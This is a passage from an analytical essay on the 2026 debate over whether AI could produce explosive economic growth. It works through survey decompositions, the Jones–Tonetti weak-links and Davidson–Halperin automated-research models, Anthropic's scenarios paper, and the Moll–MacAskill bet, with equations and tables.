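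The reason for so lopsided a result becomes clear from the formula. The calculation uses only two scenarios, because the survey asked for full ranges under rapid progress but not under the other two, which Karger and colleagues had to combine. Let $p$ be the chance that an economist gives to rapid progress, $\bar p$ its average, and $\Delta$ the extra growth that economists on average expect from it. The variance that comes from AI progress is

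$$\Delta^2\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)=\Delta^2\,\overline{p(1-p)}+\Delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where $\Delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the part due to disagreement. The published figures imply that $\Delta$ is about one percentage point. With $\bar p$ at 14%, the left side is then about 0.12, or 5% of a total variance of 2.2. Now imagine the most extreme disagreement possible, in which 14% of economists are certain of rapid progress and the rest are certain it won't happen. Disagreement about AI progress would still explain only that 5%, less than a third of what disagreement about effects explains.

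Because economists answered that rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth, the decomposition was very unlikely to favor Cunningham. That small $\Delta$ is a finding about how economists view the economy, and it supports Karger and colleagues' account of disagreement among economists. In a group that expected rapid progress to add 20 points, the same differences over $p$ would produce 400 times as much variance.

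Combining slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about AI, because economists differed most over which of the two to expect. A quarter of them gave slow progress less than 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. But their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 percentage points apart, so correcting for this would shift perhaps one or two percent of the variance. Karger and colleagues also had to drop between 11% and 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, because their overall and rapid-progress forecasts were inconsistent with each other.

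Someone who accepts the economists' near-term growth forecast for each scenario but is certain of rapid AI progress would forecast 3.3% growth. Someone who keeps the economists' odds for each scenario but expects 30% growth under rapid progress would forecast 6.2% on average. Convincing an economist that rapid progress is certain would therefore change their forecast by less than a percentage point, as long as they kept the same view of its effects.

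Two other comparisons support this. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group regularly surveyed about AI, gave rapid progress a higher probability than this survey's respondents had, but made almost the same economic forecasts. Economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely forecast only slightly higher growth than those who did not.

Karger and colleagues also found that forecasts varied more within groups than between them. Under rapid progress, the groups' median forecasts for 2025–29 ranged from 3.3% to 3.7%, while the middle half of forecasts from economists alone ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

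### Most tasks or all of them

In the survey's rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most tasks, but in growth models with weak links, growth explodes only once machines can do all of them. An economist could therefore forecast 3.5% growth in that scenario and 30% under full automation without contradiction. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may then be about whether AI will master the last tasks, an interpretation closer to Cunningham's view.

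But the wording cannot explain everything, because the scenario describes 2030 and the 3.5% figure is for 15 to 20 years later. By then, AI that shortens years of research to months would have had a long time to work on the remaining tasks. Economists' other answers suggest that they still expect AI to spread slowly. Under rapid progress, their median forecasts for 2050 are that generative AI will assist with 62% of working hours, that AI will use 15% of US electricity, and that workers will receive 45% of national income, down from 55% today. Labor's share would normally be far smaller in an economy where machines did nearly everything.

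Respondents may also have interpreted the scenarios differently. Each scenario combines progress in research, programming and robotics, so none fits someone who expects very capable software but clumsy robots. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that this could make disagreement about AI look like disagreement about economics. They think the effect is small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

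The survey is weaker evidence about takeoff modelers. Karger and colleagues picked research and engineering staff at random from AI companies and looked for policy experts at US think tanks and research institutions. Most people in those jobs have never built a growth model. Only 47 AI experts answered the question about growth, and the median could have been the same even if ten of them had expected 30%. Half of them gave at least a 10% chance to growth of 9.3% or more in the late 2040s under rapid progress. Some forecast far more, but when Karger and colleagues measured variance, they capped growth at 10% to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. A 30% forecast therefore counted the same as a 10% forecast, so the decomposition provides almost no information about explosive growth.

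Still, the AI experts' medians are a useful correction to Besiroglu's abstract. In the months around his talk, the median respondent from an AI company or policy organization expected US growth of 3% in the late 2040s, although some researchers do expect Dyson spheres.

The economists are a better sample of their profession, though not an ideal one. About 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. Of the 69 economists, 43 work on growth and technology and 24 on AI, and only two came from the pool of especially well-known economists. The economists who responded were younger and more often European than those invited, but adjusting for experience and region hardly changed the results.

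A harder problem is that respondents could give a growth rate for rapid AI progress without really picturing the world described. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently beside each question, and Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents may have stayed too close to them. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft from the month after the survey came out, Cunningham (2026) writes that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking himself what would happen if computers could do everything people can. When he did ask, he concluded that it might happen and that "things would go bananas".

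## 2026: new models from growth economists and takeoff modelers

Three papers from 2026 write out as equations the assumptions that a forecast such as 3.5% growth under rapid AI progress leaves unstated. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimate how fast machines have taken over work since 1950 and project that process forward. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek model what happens when AI automates AI research. Korinek and Jones then built a third model with three co-authors for the Anthropic Institute. Although Korinek or Jones helped write each paper, the results range from barely faster growth to infinite output within six years.

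### What past automation implies

Jones and Tonetti let machines or people do each task, whichever costs less. The output of task $i$ is

$$X_i=\psi_{k,i}K_i+\psi_{\ell,i}L_i$$

where $K_i$ and $L_i$ are the machines and workers assigned to the task, and the two $\psi$ terms measure how productive each is at it. A firm switches to machines once they become cheaper. At that moment both cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to growth. The gain comes later, because machines keep getting better at the task while people mostly do not.

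Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate them. The tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks for each part of the economy, all of which people could do in principle, and estimated how much of each task machines did in each decade. It estimated that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On these estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

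When machines take over a share $x$ of the remaining tasks, people concentrate on the others, and labor productivity rises by $x/(1-\sigma)$. With $x=1.7\%$ and the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use, the rise is 2.4% a year. Their measure of labor productivity grew by only 2.3%. That leaves nothing for people getting better at individual tasks, beyond the effect of education, which the statistics count separately. Better machines therefore have to explain the growth in total factor productivity:

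$$1.2\%\approx-0.1\%+0.35\times3.6\%$$

Here −0.1% is the contribution of better workers and everything else, 0.35 is capital's share of income, and 3.6% is how much faster machines improved than people did. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of the TFP growth since then would not have happened, because firms could have used better machines only for the tasks machines already did.

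These results all depend on the 1.7% rate. In the January version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT's estimates the "weak link" in their results. If the true rate were half as high, machines would have improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and automation would explain very little of past growth.

### Why the explosion is slow

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti let the stock of ideas $Q$ grow with research spending $R$, which is a fixed share of output:

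$$\dot Q=\bar q\,R^{\lambda}Q^{\phi}$$

They set $\lambda=1$ and $\phi=-2$, so that in the long run ideas grow one third as fast as research spending. A 1% increase in ideas makes machines 4.13% more productive ($\theta_k$) and people 0.5% more productive ($\theta_\ell$). Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output, which pays for more research. The strength of this loop is

$$\Phi=\frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(\theta_\ell+\frac{s}{1-s}\,\theta_k\right)\approx\frac13\,(0.5+0.57\times4.13)\approx0.95$$

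where $s$ is capital's long-run share of income, about 36%. Growth explodes if $\Phi$ is above 1. If it is below 1 and population grows at a rate $n$, growth in income per person eventually settles at

$$g_y=\frac{\Phi\,n}{1-\Phi}=\frac{0.95\times1\%}{0.05}=19\%$$

Even in the calibration that Jones and Tonetti describe as not explosive, growth eventually exceeds the 15% threshold, though this takes centuries. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at a constant growth rate.

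The 19% is also sensitive to the model's assumptions. It would halve if population grew by 0.5% a year instead of 1%, and would be 9% if $\Phi$ were 0.90. The March draft's numbers agree with each other only if its calibration table lists two parameters in the wrong order. As printed, those parameters would give $\Phi=1.13$ and explosive growth.

The January version did have an explosion in its baseline. It used a higher elasticity and a larger gap between machines and people. In March, Jones and Tonetti added a second calibration, in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry:

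| | January | March, past patterns | March, computer industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| How much faster machines improve than people | 5.0 points a year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Strength of the loop, $\Phi$ | 1.40 | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Income per person in 2060, compared with constant growth | 19% higher | 13% higher | Infinite by about then |

In the computer calibration, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. That is still slow for a loop twice as strong as an explosion requires. Jones and Tonetti explain why with a simplified equation, in which output becomes infinite after

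$$t=\frac{1}{(\Phi-1)\,g_0}$$

years, where $g_0$ is the initial growth rate. With $\Phi=2.06$ and $g_0=4.2\%$, this gives a little over 22 years. The full model takes about 40, because people still do some of the essential tasks for most of that time. With the January values, $\Phi=1.40$ and $g_0=1.4\%$, the formula gives 178 years. A loop that starts from ordinary economic growth needs decades to build up speed even when it is strong.

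Jones and Tonetti also compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people keep about 3% of tasks forever. Growth explodes in the first case and falls toward 0.5% in the second. But if automation follows past patterns, the two paths look the same for the next 75 years, so it hardly matters over that period whether AI will master the last tasks. In the computer calibration, it matters by mid-century. The wording of Karger and colleagues' survey left this question open.

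### Which assumptions bring it forward

The elasticity and the automation rate both affect $\Phi$. Jones and Tonetti give an approximation that shows how:

$$\Phi\approx\frac{0.5\%+x/(1-\sigma)}{3\%}$$

The 0.5% is how fast people improve at their tasks, a figure they chose by introspection, and the 3% is initial growth in total output. Other values of $x$ and $\sigma$ give:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | $\sigma=0.2$ | $\sigma=0.3$ | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=0.6$ |
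|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half ChatGPT's estimate) | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 1.7% (private business) | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.30 | 1.58 |
| 4% (computer industry) | 1.83 | 2.07 | 2.83 | 3.50 |

At the historical automation rate, growth explodes if the elasticity is above about 0.32. No estimate that Jones and Tonetti cite is precise enough to show whether the actual elasticity is above that threshold. Growth explodes for every elasticity in the table at the computer industry's automation rate, and for none at half the historical rate.

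More productive research also brings the acceleration forward. In January, Jones and Tonetti modeled a one-time 25% increase in research productivity. After 20 years, income per person was 22% above its old trend, compared with 4% without the increase. The effect is large because in that version of the model, each 1% growth in ideas supports about 4.2% growth in income. Raising idea growth from 1% to 1.25% a year therefore adds roughly one percentage point to economic growth. They acknowledge that the 25% is arbitrary.

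### Objections to the weak-links model

In March, Dominic Coey criticized the January version and suggested five changes. He thought it was a sound way to measure past automation but was unlikely to persuade anyone optimistic about AI, because a growth economist could have built it ten years earlier.

The first was to let researchers target bottlenecks. In the model, new ideas raise machine productivity by the same percentage on every task, but in reality the scarcest tasks would offer inventors the largest rewards. This is a fair point about the equations, but inventors had the same incentive in the past, and the 1.7% already includes the results of their response to it. Directed research would speed up growth beyond the model's forecast only if AI made research easier to direct, or if the rewards became much larger.

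Coey also doubted that the research parameters would stay the same. AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would raise $\phi$. Raising $\phi$ only slightly, from −2 to −1.86, would bring the March baseline to the threshold for an explosion, and raising it to −1 would bring $\Phi$ to 1.43. Nobody has measured how AI affects $\phi$, so it is hard to be confident in the baseline's slow growth beyond the next few decades.

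His third suggestion was to add digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment in AI. But machines in the model are already perfect substitutes for people within each task, and investment already increases the number of machines. Digital workers would make a difference only if they were good at tasks that ordinary machines do badly, so the suggestion is a claim about how general AI will be. His fourth suggestion was that people and AI might do bottleneck tasks together. If AI raised people's own rate of improvement from 0.5% to 1% a year, the approximation above would put $\Phi$ at about 1.14.

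Finally, Coey suggested separating ideas about AI from other ideas. With a single stock of ideas, the model cannot represent AI that improves itself faster than it improves the rest of the economy. He conceded that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

The version that Jones and Tonetti released on March 29, eighteen days after Coey's post, does not mention him, but its computer calibration partly addresses his complaint that the model only extrapolates the past. Its acknowledgments now include Philip Trammell and a seminar audience at METR, so takeoff modelers and AI evaluators had discussed the work with Jones and Tonetti by then.

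Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (July 2026) followed a talk by Jones at the Manifest conference. According to the post, the paper's elasticity was now 0.2, and growth reached 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, which assumes "Moore's Law everywhere". Jones had already shown growth rising through 13.0% in that scenario in a talk at Stanford in May. In the March version, with an elasticity of 0.3, growth had been just under 10% by 2040. Lowering the elasticity alone should have slowed growth, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed something else in the calibration.

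Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and attributes nearly all of the disagreement to differing expectations about robots. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to do for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that the economy needs for growth. After that, inputs such as energy would be the weak links, and the difficulty of replacing human labor would no longer matter.

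This repeats Cunningham's diagnosis that the disagreement is about AI, not economics. The table above partly supports it, since varying the automation rate can change $\Phi$ more than varying the elasticity. But the argument depends on robots mastering physical work as quickly as AI has mastered tests of reasoning, and the main evidence offered is METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which cover computer work. Bayesian Investor also says Jones's model would produce 30% growth under these assumptions, but doesn't run the model.

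### Feedback between fields of research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with the separation Coey had asked for. An earlier draft had circulated in 2025, so the paper was not a reply to him. The model keeps the semi-endogenous framework but divides research into sectors, and progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better software, for example, can help design better chips, which run more software.

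The model combines technological feedback between research sectors with economic feedback, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if their combined strength exceeds the drag from ideas getting harder to find. A loop too weak to cause explosive growth alone can therefore do so in combination with others.

A simplified calculation shows how the loops add up. Let $E$ be the supply of AI research labor, which is the quality of AI software multiplied by the computing power that runs it. Suppose AI does a share $f_i$ of the research in sector $i$, the elasticity between research tasks is 1, and the number of human researchers is constant. If $r_i$ is the return to research effort, technology in that sector can keep growing at the rate $r_if_i\,g_E$. Software ($S$) and chip technology ($H$) both add to $E$, as does spending on chips. If each 1% of growth in $E$ raises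 that spending by $q$%, then steady growth requires

$$g_E=(r_Sf_S+r_Hf_H+q)\,g_E$$

If the bracket is less than 1, the feedback dies out. If it is greater than 1, every round of improvement is larger than the one before. The threshold for an explosion is therefore

$$r_Sf_S+r_Hf_H+q>1$$

Suppose AI does all software research, but the return there is only 0.7 because some experiments remain slow. AI also does 5% of chip research, where Epoch estimated a return of 5.2. Finally, each 1% of extra AI labor raises spending on chips by 0.07%:

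| Source of feedback | Strength | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software research, 100% automated | $0.7\times1=0.70$ | 0.70 |
| Chip research, 5% automated | $5.2\times0.05=0.26$ | 0.96 |
| Higher output pays for more chips | 0.07 | 1.03 |

No single loop reaches 1, and software and chips together fall just short, but all three together produce an explosion. This result depends heavily on the inputs. With Epoch's estimate of 1.25 for software, the software loop would be enough by itself. If the return to chip research were about one third, as economists estimate for the whole US economy, the contribution from chips would shrink from 0.26 to less than 0.02, and the total would be 0.79, which is below 1.

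Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

The contrast with Jones and Tonetti's 40 years comes partly from the starting speed. In their formula for the time to infinity, an explosion within six years would require $\Phi$ to be about 5 if growth started at 4.2% a year, but only 1.17 if the loop started in a field already growing at a continuous rate of 100% a year. AI software and chips improve far faster than the economy as a whole, so feedback that starts there can be much weaker and still become explosive quickly.

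This makes the six-year result easier to understand but no more likely, because the simulation assumes that software research is fully automated. Someone who thinks AI will continue to need people to choose research questions or check results could accept every equation in the paper and still expect no explosion.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (September 2026) presents the third model, which calculates American output, wages and unemployment by 2030 under different expectations about AI. Its inputs include those shown in MIT's calculator, such as how many tasks AI affects and how often people use it, as well as how much of that use is automation and how many new tasks AI creates for people. The model uses an elasticity of 0.5 throughout. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios.

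They treat each performance of a task as a separate input. If AI reviews some contracts and people review the rest, the two sets of reviews are imperfect substitutes, with the same elasticity of 0.5. Slow adoption therefore creates weak links even within a task that AI can do very well. If AI did half the reviews and could do them in unlimited quantity, the task's output would only double, by the two-task formula in the first section.

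The results span most of the published forecasts. Some of the figures come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| US GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth by 2030 | Less than half a point faster | About twice the normal rate | 15% a year |
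| Workers' share of income (60% today) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Forecasts of similar size | Acemoglu; the OECD economists | Goldman Sachs; McKinsey; Aghion and Bunel; Penn Wharton | GATE; Korinek and Suh; Davidson's 2023 takeoff model |

Almost all of the difference between scenarios arises after 2027, so growth in the extreme scenario is much faster at the end of the six years than on average. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and the United States would still reach the 15% threshold in 2030.

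Workers would gain little from this on average. Wages in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, would be 11.5% lower than without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers would be unemployed. Wages in other occupations, such as construction and electrical work, would be 34% higher because that work would be scarce. Total labor income would be about \$20 trillion with or without AI, because workers would receive 45% of a \$44.4 trillion economy instead of 60% of a \$33.5 trillion one.

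Putting the forecasts on one scale makes it easier to see what each one requires someone to believe. Moving from Acemoglu's forecast to one the size of GATE's requires changing only the inputs about AI, not the view of how tasks combine. However, the scenarios match the original forecasts only in the size of the outcome. GATE reaches fast growth by automating physical as well as cognitive work, and Acemoglu's total covers ten years instead of six. The scenarios show that one economic model can produce all of these numbers, but not that the forecasters differ only in their views of AI.

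The authors also asked 10,980 American adults in August when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much it would help. The median answers produce an economy close to the substantial scenario, with growth around twice its normal rate, and about 10% of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the public's median forecast of growth for 2025–29 had been only 2.4%. The two surveys were months apart and asked different people, but the gap still suggests that many people have not connected their expectations about AI with those about the economy, or think the connection is weaker than the model assumes.

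### Why automated research adds so little by 2030

In this third model, AI's effect on research raises labor productivity by well under 1% by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Korinek co-wrote both this paper and the paper with the six-year singularity. The two papers differ in three assumptions.

The first is the time available, because *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* stops in 2030 and ideas accumulate slowly from the ordinary rate of progress. Suppose technology would grow by 1% a year without AI, and AI raises effective research effort steadily, from no increase in 2026 to 50% in 2030. Growth would then be 0.25 percentage points a year higher on average, and after four years technology would be about 1% better than it would have been without AI. If the 50% increase were permanent, technology would eventually be about 14% better, using the ratio of one third between technology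 and research effort, but most of that gain would come long after 2030.

The papers also treat physical work in research differently. In the scenarios, AI speeds up only the cognitive part of research, and physical tasks such as running experiments remain weak links. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, AI fully automates one field, software, where much less of the work is physical. Both assumptions could be right about the research they describe, and they would conflict only over how much progress in software speeds up the rest of science.

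Finally, the scenarios leave out some of the feedback between research and automation. Better AI raises research effort, but the resulting ideas do not improve AI. Korinek, Jones and their co-authors acknowledge that the model therefore cannot produce a singularity, and that it probably understates the effect on innovation. According to Anthropic, more than one economist who reviewed a draft made the same criticism. Others thought the extreme scenario should be treated only as a thought experiment, or that the modest one was already too low given the data. The reviewers included Acemoglu, Benjamin Jones, Tonetti and Cunningham, but Anthropic does not say who made which comment.

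Anthropic says that AI as capable as the extreme scenario assumes would probably require systems that improve themselves. The feedback loop that Davidson and colleagues model then helps explain the scenario's inputs, even though the equations don't contain it. The small contribution from research in the results is therefore poor evidence that automated research would have little effect on growth.

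### What the models share, and their elasticities

By 2026 the two groups were using more of each other's work. Jones and Tonetti combine automated research with output that pays for more research, as takeoff modelers do. They cite Davidson, GATE and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* among work showing how growth could explode. In his May talk, Jones concluded that "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" He also said that AI would change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet had between 1990 and 2020. Davidson had already used Jones's account of diminishing returns in 2021. His new model adds separate research sectors and directly tests the bottlenecks he had admitted spending very little time on.

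They still use different elasticities. The last column below applies a formula from Jones and Tonetti, $(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$, to the case where AI can do unlimited amounts of tasks that make up a third of the economy, which is their estimate for cognitive labor:

| Model | Elasticity between tasks | Rise in GDP from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, summer 2026, as Bayesian Investor reports | 0.2 | 11% |
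| Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | 0.3 | 19% |
| Benjamin Jones's 2021 review | about 0.37 | 27% |
| Jones and Tonetti, January 2026 | 0.5 | 50% |
| *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* | 0.5 | 50% |
| GATE, 2025 | 0.61 | 87% |
| Davidson's reply to Benjamin Jones, 2021 | 0.67 | 125% |

These are one-time gains, calculated as if displaced workers do no other work. If those workers were equally useful in the remaining tasks, the 19% gain would be nearly 80%.

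Jones and Tonetti offer the best argument so far for a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. Takeoff modelers had borrowed estimates of how easily capital replaces labor, though nobody had shown how those relate to substitution between tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms respond to higher wages both by using less of the tasks that need people and by giving some of those tasks to machines. Estimates for capital and labor include both responses, so they should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. On this argument, the estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 behind GATE's default are upper limits on that elasticity.

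However, the argument doesn't establish 0.3, which is the average in one literature review. The other studies Jones and Tonetti cite would allow a task elasticity of up to 0.5 or even 0.7. Their other evidence is Jones's example of computers, whose share of income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. That suggests an elasticity below 1 but doesn't show how far below. The value of 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* comes from Anders Humlum's study of substitution between three broad groups of occupations. This is closer to what the models need, but three groups only roughly approximate thousands of tasks. Jones has used 0.3 and 0.5 in papers six months apart, which is reasonable because the evidence doesn't settle the choice between them.

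The speed of automation separates the models more than the elasticity does. GATE forecasts growth above 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, while Jones and Tonetti find that machines already do 81% of tasks and growth is still 2%. The two percentages count different things, since GATE starts from the work people do today and Jones and Tonetti start from a list that goes back to 1950. The share of *remaining* human tasks that machines take over each year is easier to compare. It is 1.7% in Jones and Tonetti's historical data. On the compute trend built into GATE, it is about 11% when AI can do 30% of tasks. The formula $x/(1-\sigma)$ then gives the yearly rise in labor productivity from people concentrating on fewer tasks:

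| Speed of automation | Jones and Tonetti's elasticity (0.3) | GATE's elasticity (0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| Historical (1.7% of remaining tasks a year) | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| GATE at 30% automation (about 11%) | 15% | 27% |

Switching from one elasticity to the other multiplies the gain by 1.8, while switching from the historical speed to GATE's multiplies it by more than six. Jones and Tonetti take the historical speed from ChatGPT's assessment of the past 75 years. GATE's speed comes from a relationship between computing power and automation that GATE's developers call made up.

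## August to November 2026: a bet and the argument over double-digit growth

Nobody can measure in advance how fast AI will take over work, so the 2026 models could not show how fast the economy will grow. In the second half of the year, several participants publicly endorsed a view, and a few bet money on theirs.

On July 13, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released an open letter. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy on a scale "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Acemoglu signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief scientist Jeff Dean and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. SiliconANGLE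 (2026) also counted nearly two dozen employees of Anthropic and OpenAI among the signatories.

The quoted sentences use "may" and "could" and give no growth rate, so people who expect 3% growth and people who expect 30% can both sign them. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist, signed the letter but complained that it gave governments no principle to follow.

Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that the acceleration of AI around the start of 2026 had surprised him, and that AI would "definitely" be able to do 10% of tasks or jobs within ten years. This may not be an increase on his 2024 forecast. He had then expected AI to meaningfully affect 4.6% of tasks, but that figure covered only tasks where using AI would be profitable, and he had put the share that AI could do at 20%. Replacing 4.6% with 10% in his formula would raise the ten-year productivity gain from 0.66% to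 1.4%, or about 0.14 percentage points a year.

### A bet at four to one

In mid-August the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on the social network X, and the philosopher William MacAskill replied with terms. The fast-growth side wins if US real GDP per person reaches 15% above its earlier peak by the end of 2033. That peak must come at least a year before the quarter being compared. The population figure counts only humans, even if official statistics later include AI systems. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sets out three wagers. MacAskill staked \$10,000 against Moll's \$40,000, while Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked \$25,000 against \$100,000 from Andrew Ho.

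At these odds, someone on the fast-growth side who thinks the chance of winning is $p$ gains 4 with probability $p$ and loses 1 otherwise. The bet breaks even when $4p=1-p$, or $p=20\%$. The fast-growth side should therefore think the chance is above 20% and the other side should think it is below, but the odds do not show by how much. MacAskill could accept the same terms whether he thought the chance was 25% or 90%.

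Even the 20% holds only if a dollar is worth as much after a boom as without one. Let $v$ be the value of a dollar in the boom relative to its value otherwise. The break-even probability becomes

$$p=\frac{1}{1+4v}$$

A common assumption is that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, which gives:

| Bettors' income in the boom, compared with no boom | Break-even probability |
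|---|---|
| The same | 20% |
| 15% higher | 22% |
| Twice as high | 33% |
| Four times as high | 50% |
| Ten times as high | 71% |

The effect applies to both bettors. If the boom would double everyone's income, MacAskill should want a chance above 33% before he bets, but Moll could think the chance was 30% and still be happy to take the other side, because he would be paying from a much larger income. A single year of 15% growth makes little difference, so the correction is large only for people who expect the boom to continue. For MacAskill, it depends instead on how much good a charity working on AI safety or similar risks could still do after growth had taken off, because Moll would pay his \$40,000 to such a charity.

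Matthew Barnett dealt with the problem differently in two bets he made in 2023, which Bet On It reprints. He staked \$1,000 against \$4,000 from Ted Sanders, and \$500 against \$2,000 from Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, again at odds of four to one. But the bettors defined the stakes as amounts of a US stock index fund bought in July 2023 because, as Caplan explained, \$2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right. If share prices rise in step with incomes, the larger payout cancels the lower value of each dollar, and the break-even probability returns to 20%. Moll and MacAskill adjust their stakes only for consumer prices, which protects the winner from inflation but does not increase the payout as incomes grow.

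Barnett needs 30% growth of the whole world economy but has until 2043, while MacAskill needs 15% growth in one country and has a little over seven years. Because the terms differ, the identical odds do not show that the bettors agree across the two cases.

Caplan argued that bottlenecks, above all political ones, would prevent such rapid growth. He asked how world output could "more than double in a year" when it takes a decade to collect the permits for a building. Barnett needs only a 30% rise to win the bet, though slow permits would obstruct that too. Caplan also denied that AI could persuade regulators to drop their rules, arguing that there is a limit to how persuasive anyone can be.

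It is also hard to infer much from the size of the stakes. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, points out that people who expect AI to transform the economy can buy shares, and that some of them recommend options that pay off if the stock market rises sharply. Anyone with those alternatives has little financial reason to seek a bet with an economist. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) treats the wager as a sign of honest disagreement and sides with Moll.

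Clancy and Besiroglu's numbers from 2023 show what a chance of 20% would require. Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI could match people at everything, so he would need about a 31% chance of such AI arriving in time. At Clancy's 10 to 20%, even certainty that it would arrive would barely be enough. (The comparison is rough, because they had in mind a whole decade of faster growth, which is a much harder condition than one year at 15%.)

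### The case against double digits

On September 9, Moll and the economist Alex Imas published their reasons in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They begin with the forecasts they oppose: 10 to 15% a year from Dario Amodei, 30% and more from Leopold Aschenbrenner, and "economic doublings" in the 2030s from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, think an explosion in its capabilities is already happening, and link to an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and call 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline.

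That baseline is higher than most economists' forecasts. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median economist expected 3.5% growth in the late 2040s even if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. Moll and Imas are skeptical of explosive growth but still expect growth to double.

Their claim is also broader than Moll's bet. If growth per person reached 12% in 2036, they would be wrong and Moll would still have won his \$10,000.

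They advise readers to think about levels before growth rates. Making the country twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a great deal, but it takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make the country ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

This is a good argument against casual talk of decades of 15% growth, but a weaker one against a short burst. Moll and Imas note that if growth starts slowly, it has to be faster later to reach the same level. In their example of a doubling in 15 years, if growth stayed at 2% for the first ten, it would have to average 10.4% a year for the last five. Moll could lose the bet even if the economy grew much less than that overall. If it grew by 2% a year in fourteen of the years and 15% in the other, it would be only about 52% larger at the end, but he would lose if the fast year came before 2034.

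### Five conditions

Moll and Imas agree that nothing in growth theory rules out double-digit growth. They show that a textbook model in which capital replaces labor produces it from unremarkable-looking numbers. They object that such models rest on five unstated assumptions, all of which have to hold: automation is fast and reaches the whole economy, people keep spending heavily on what machines make, someone buys the output and firms invest to produce it, AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much value, and automated research makes technology advance explosively.

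History helps their case most on the pace of automation. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam in American industry until 1920. Electric light took about 30 years to reach half of homes, and personal computers took about as long. In an approximation from Jones and Tonetti's model, moving people to the tasks not yet automated raises labor productivity by 10% a year only if machines take over about 7% of those tasks annually at an elasticity of 0.3, or 4% at GATE's 0.61. Jones and Tonetti put the historical rate at 1.7%.

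The fast-growth side has two replies. The first is that AI, unlike electricity, may speed up its own adoption, for instance by handling the compliance work that delays new systems. The second is Bayesian Investor's argument from July that software is no longer the main obstacle to replacing human labor with robots, because AI systems can now learn unfamiliar work. If so, physical jobs would be automated within a few years of office jobs. The first reply seems right for tasks inside a firm, but much less so for approvals from a licensing board that meets once a quarter. The second would answer Moll and Imas directly, but it is a forecast that depends on millions of robots that have not yet been built.

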